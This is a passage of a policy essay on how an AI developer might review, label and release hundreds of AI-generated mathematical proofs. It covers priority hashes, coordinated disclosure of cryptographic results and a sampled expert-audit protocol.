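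| Outside access to the model | Claims about the model that nobody can test | Possible misuse, and no check of any theorem |

If OpenAI had required formal proofs in October, it would have held back 419 main results. The delay would also have varied by field, since a correct geometry paper might have waited much longer than an equally good one in number theory.

Confidential reviewers can catch an argument taken from someone else's work before its release embarrasses the company or hurts that person. However, a reviewer who doubts a lemma can't ask the colleague who knows it best. The reviewer may also have to let a student spend months on a problem that the manuscript has solved.

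Labels are cheap, and the A-0 to A-3 scale proposed by Tian and Narayanan could serve as a starting point. Except in unusual cases, they would not publish a claimed theorem until its authors, qualified experts or a proof assistant had checked the whole argument. They also classify how people and AI formulated the problem, how the AI worked and who wrote the explanation. A label for an invented paper might read:

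- Theorem 1.1: formal proof with the three standard axioms; a named number theorist compared the statement with the paper.
- Theorem 1.4: nobody has checked the complete proof, which relies on one unverified manuscript.
- Origin: a person posed the problem, and the model received one prompt.

A reader who cites Theorem 1.4 may leave out the label, and the next reader will then take it for an ordinary theorem. OpenAI's public log of revisions helps only readers who check it. OpenAI already supplies a citation block with each paper, so it could include the version and status there.

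When results are released in small batches, the number of available reviewers limits how quickly they can come out. First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 solutions in June. If 30 referees each read one paper a month and every paper needs two readers, they finish 15 papers a month. At that rate, 722 papers would take four years. The company can at least use each batch to improve the next, for example by correcting a model that tends to skip exceptional cases.

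Outside access would let mathematicians try the model on new problems and ask it to explain difficult steps, but the same model may also be good at breaking into computers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and reserved its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI could give mathematicians similar early access, but choosing only a few would create another two-tier system. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* had already warned in June that new incentives could disadvantage researchers without access.

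Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no AI company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Patel is mainly concerned with AI safety, but the rule would also shorten the period in which only the developer can rerun a model to reproduce its result. A company could still keep a model private if it never used that model to build another.

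### Claiming priority without showing the proof

A developer may worry that someone else will publish first while reviewers are still reading. Scientists once dealt with this by publishing their results as anagrams. In 1676 Robert Hooke printed the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*, and two years later he rearranged them into his law of springs, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force").

The modern equivalent is a cryptographic commitment. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. If anyone changes even a comma in the file, the string changes completely, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same string. The developer proceeds as follows:

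1. It adds a long random number to the manuscript. Without this, an outsider could guess the contents of a short file and confirm the guess by hashing it.
2. It publishes the hash in a dated public record that it can't alter.
3. When the review is over, it publishes the manuscript and the random number. Anyone can compute the hash again and see that it matches.

This shows that the developer had the manuscript on that date, but not that the proof is correct. A dishonest developer could also commit to two manuscripts, one proving a conjecture and one refuting it, and reveal only the one that turns out to be correct. To rule this out, the developer should say how many manuscripts it has committed to and promise to reveal all of them by a fixed date.

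First Proof used a related method when it posted encrypted answers to its February problems. Scientific American reports that experts were questioning some plausible AI solutions almost as soon as the organizers decrypted the answers. Open problems have no such answer, so experts would have to start from the revealed proof.

Publishing only a hash also leaves students unaware that somebody may have solved the problem they are working on. The company could name the problem alongside the hash, but if the proof is wrong, this may drive people away from a problem that is still open. A zero-knowledge proof would help in principle, because it can convince outsiders that a valid formal proof of a statement exists without revealing that proof. The company would need a formal proof first, and if it had hundreds of thousands of lines, creating the zero-knowledge proof could take a very large amount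 of extra computation.

### The Harvard summit

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) came out of a meeting at Harvard on October 22–23, attended by 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. The report covers the profession as a whole, but several of its proposals apply to how companies publish.

The participants want mathematicians to build connected, curated repositories, and mention repositories for AI-generated results among the new ways to publish. Such a repository could host OpenAI's papers independently, as AGMAI asked. The participants see formal proofs as a supplement to existing practice, with subject experts guiding the libraries.

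For papers with many authors, they suggest listing each person's role, such as analysis, validation or writing, as laboratory scientists do. When the roles are unclear, the authors should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if they have a formal proof or use an AI checker. Many of the October manuscripts would not have met that standard when they appeared, since people at OpenAI did not yet understand them.

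The proposals on credit deal with a harm that verification can't prevent. The participants want departments to value an independent proof or meaningful partial progress even when an AI result overlaps with it. They also want mathematicians to stop valuing the first proof most, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work, and to count turning an important verified AI proof into readable mathematics as a contribution.

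A student whose thesis problem OpenAI has solved would then still have something to show a hiring committee. If being first mattered less, companies would also have less reason to rush. But none of this works until hiring committees adopt it, and the participants admit that some changes may temporarily add to faculty workload. They also suggest that departments consider accepting research statements without future plans, perhaps because anyone with a strong model could use a good plan to decide what to try next.

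### Results that could help an attacker

It is reasonable to publish a theorem about prime numbers as soon as possible, but it would be reckless to do the same with a fast way to compute the secret keys that protect online banking.

Security researchers handle dangerous findings through coordinated disclosure. They privately tell the people who can fix the flaw and agree on a deadline for publication, often about 90 days away. They publish the details when a fix is ready or the deadline passes. Without a deadline, the people responsible for the software might delay the fix indefinitely.

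Attacks on cryptography are harder to handle because fixing the weakness may mean replacing a method in millions of devices. In 2005, cryptographers described a serious weakness in SHA-1, a widely used hash function, and people were still replacing it in 2017. That year a team from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. They published the files immediately but held back the code for 90 days. The files were enough for anyone to confirm that the attack worked, but not to repeat it.

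An AI company could follow that example. If its model found a way to forge digital signatures, staff would test it only on keys they had made themselves, then privately warn the maintainers of the main cryptographic software and the bodies that set standards. The company would first announce publicly what users should replace, and release the full proof later. Publishing a hash of the proof at the start could secure the company's credit for it.

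Coordinated disclosure fails if news of a flaw leaks before the fix is ready. Attackers can then start looking for the flaw while users have nothing to install. The maintainers may have to publish a fix they have barely tested, and the owners of affected websites may have to choose between staying exposed and going offline.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking the result, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten people and 40% with 50. This is a reason not to send a dangerous proof through ordinary review. Even a hint may let someone with a strong model rediscover the flaw, so the company should publish the hash without a title. It should also have a public warning ready from the first day, in case it has to issue one overnight.

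### A protocol for 400 unverified results

Suppose a developer has 400 new results in mathematics, none with a formal proof. The following protocol would take 90 days. The numbers are invented, except for the probabilities, which are calculated from them.

On day 1 the developer publishes a hash of each of its 400 papers. It also gives an outside nonprofit the manuscripts, the rules below and a list of every problem the model attempted. Over the next two weeks the developer searches the literature, rewrites the papers and runs an AI checker on them. It removes anything that could help an attacker and handles that material separately. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all 400 papers get through this stage.

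The developer then maps which papers rely on which. If three or more papers use the same lemma, the developer treats that lemma as a separate result, so that someone checks it thoroughly once. Outside specialists rate the importance of each problem, and the nonprofit sorts the results into three groups.

| Group | Results | Check | Expert readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous problems, and results that at least three others rely on | 20 | Two experts | 40 |
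| Other important problems, and results that one or two others rely on | 80 | One expert | 80 |
| Everything else | 300 | Random audit of 60 | 60 |

This takes 180 readings, compared with 800 if two experts read every paper. If each reading takes a week, 60 experts could finish in nine weeks by working one week in three. At $5,000 per reading, the total would be $900,000, which is within the range estimated earlier for the cost of the computing behind the October release. A formal proof could replace the two experts for some of the top 20, but someone would still have to check that the formal statement matches the one in the paper.

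Papers in the first two groups come out as soon as they pass, in batches that reviewers and readers can handle. No paper can pass before the papers it relies on. In October, the result on Hilbert's tenth problem would have had to wait until the two theorems it uses had passed. If a reviewer had caught the wrong sign in the Hodge manuscript, the rule would also have stopped the two papers that depended on the faulty construction.

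For the remaining 300 papers, the developer specifies in advance that a paper fails if its written proof does not establish the main theorem, even if an expert can see how to repair it. Repairable proofs must count as failures because nobody will repair the 240 papers outside the sample. The group passes if the experts find at most one failure among the 60 sampled papers.

| Failures among the 300 | Chance that the group passes |
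|---|---|
| 3 (1%) | 90% |
| 15 (5%) | 16% |
| 30 (10%) | less than 1% |

If the audit finds no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 13 of the 300 papers fail. If it finds one, that limit rises to 21. Both limits assume that the experts miss nothing. The developer prints the audit result on each paper and states whether anyone has read that paper in full.

Two failures stop the release of this group. The developer then looks for the cause, such as a theorem the model keeps misquoting, and searches the whole group for it. After the repairs, the nonprofit has to draw a new sample, because the developer has already corrected the old one.

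On day 90 the developer reveals every manuscript it committed to, except those with security consequences, so even a batch that fails badly can't stay secret for years. Papers that have not passed come out as unverified claims, with the reviewers' objections attached.

### Delay, gatekeeping and the choice of reviewers

During a 90-day delay, a doctoral student may keep working on a problem that somebody has already solved. Under the assumptions used earlier, when readers would otherwise find an error within a year, the delay saves researchers time only if more than 20% of the proofs are wrong. If errors would go unnoticed for three years, the threshold is about 8%. Many batches may have lower error rates than that, which supports Litt's case for publishing at once.

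The objection is persuasive for the 300 minor results. A developer could publish them on the first day as unchecked manuscripts and use the audit only to decide whether they deserve a better label. The case for waiting is stronger for the top 20, because an error in one of them can spread to many other papers.

The protocol also gives a few specialists a good deal of influence, since they decide which problems count as important and may favor fashionable fields. They can't suppress a result, though, because everything without security consequences comes out by day 90. A researcher who needs a lower-ranked paper sooner could ask the nonprofit to move it up. The rules should apply only to bulk releases, because an independent mathematician who has used AI to prove one theorem can't pay for an audit and can usually explain the proof in person.

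The most serious objection is that a company might choose reviewers who are likely to approve its work. Confidential review is especially vulnerable to this because outsiders can't see who declined or objected. In the protocol, the nonprofit therefore draws the sample and assigns the experts after the hashes have fixed the manuscripts. It pays the experts the same fee whatever they conclude and publishes every report. AGMAI's rule for research funding similarly separates the company that pays from the institution that decides.

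The nonprofit would still depend on the company's money and might hope for another contract. It could reduce suspicion of bias by adding proofs with known errors to the sample and publishing how many of them the reviewers caught. If the reviewers missed half of these flawed proofs, an audit that found no errors would deserve little trust.
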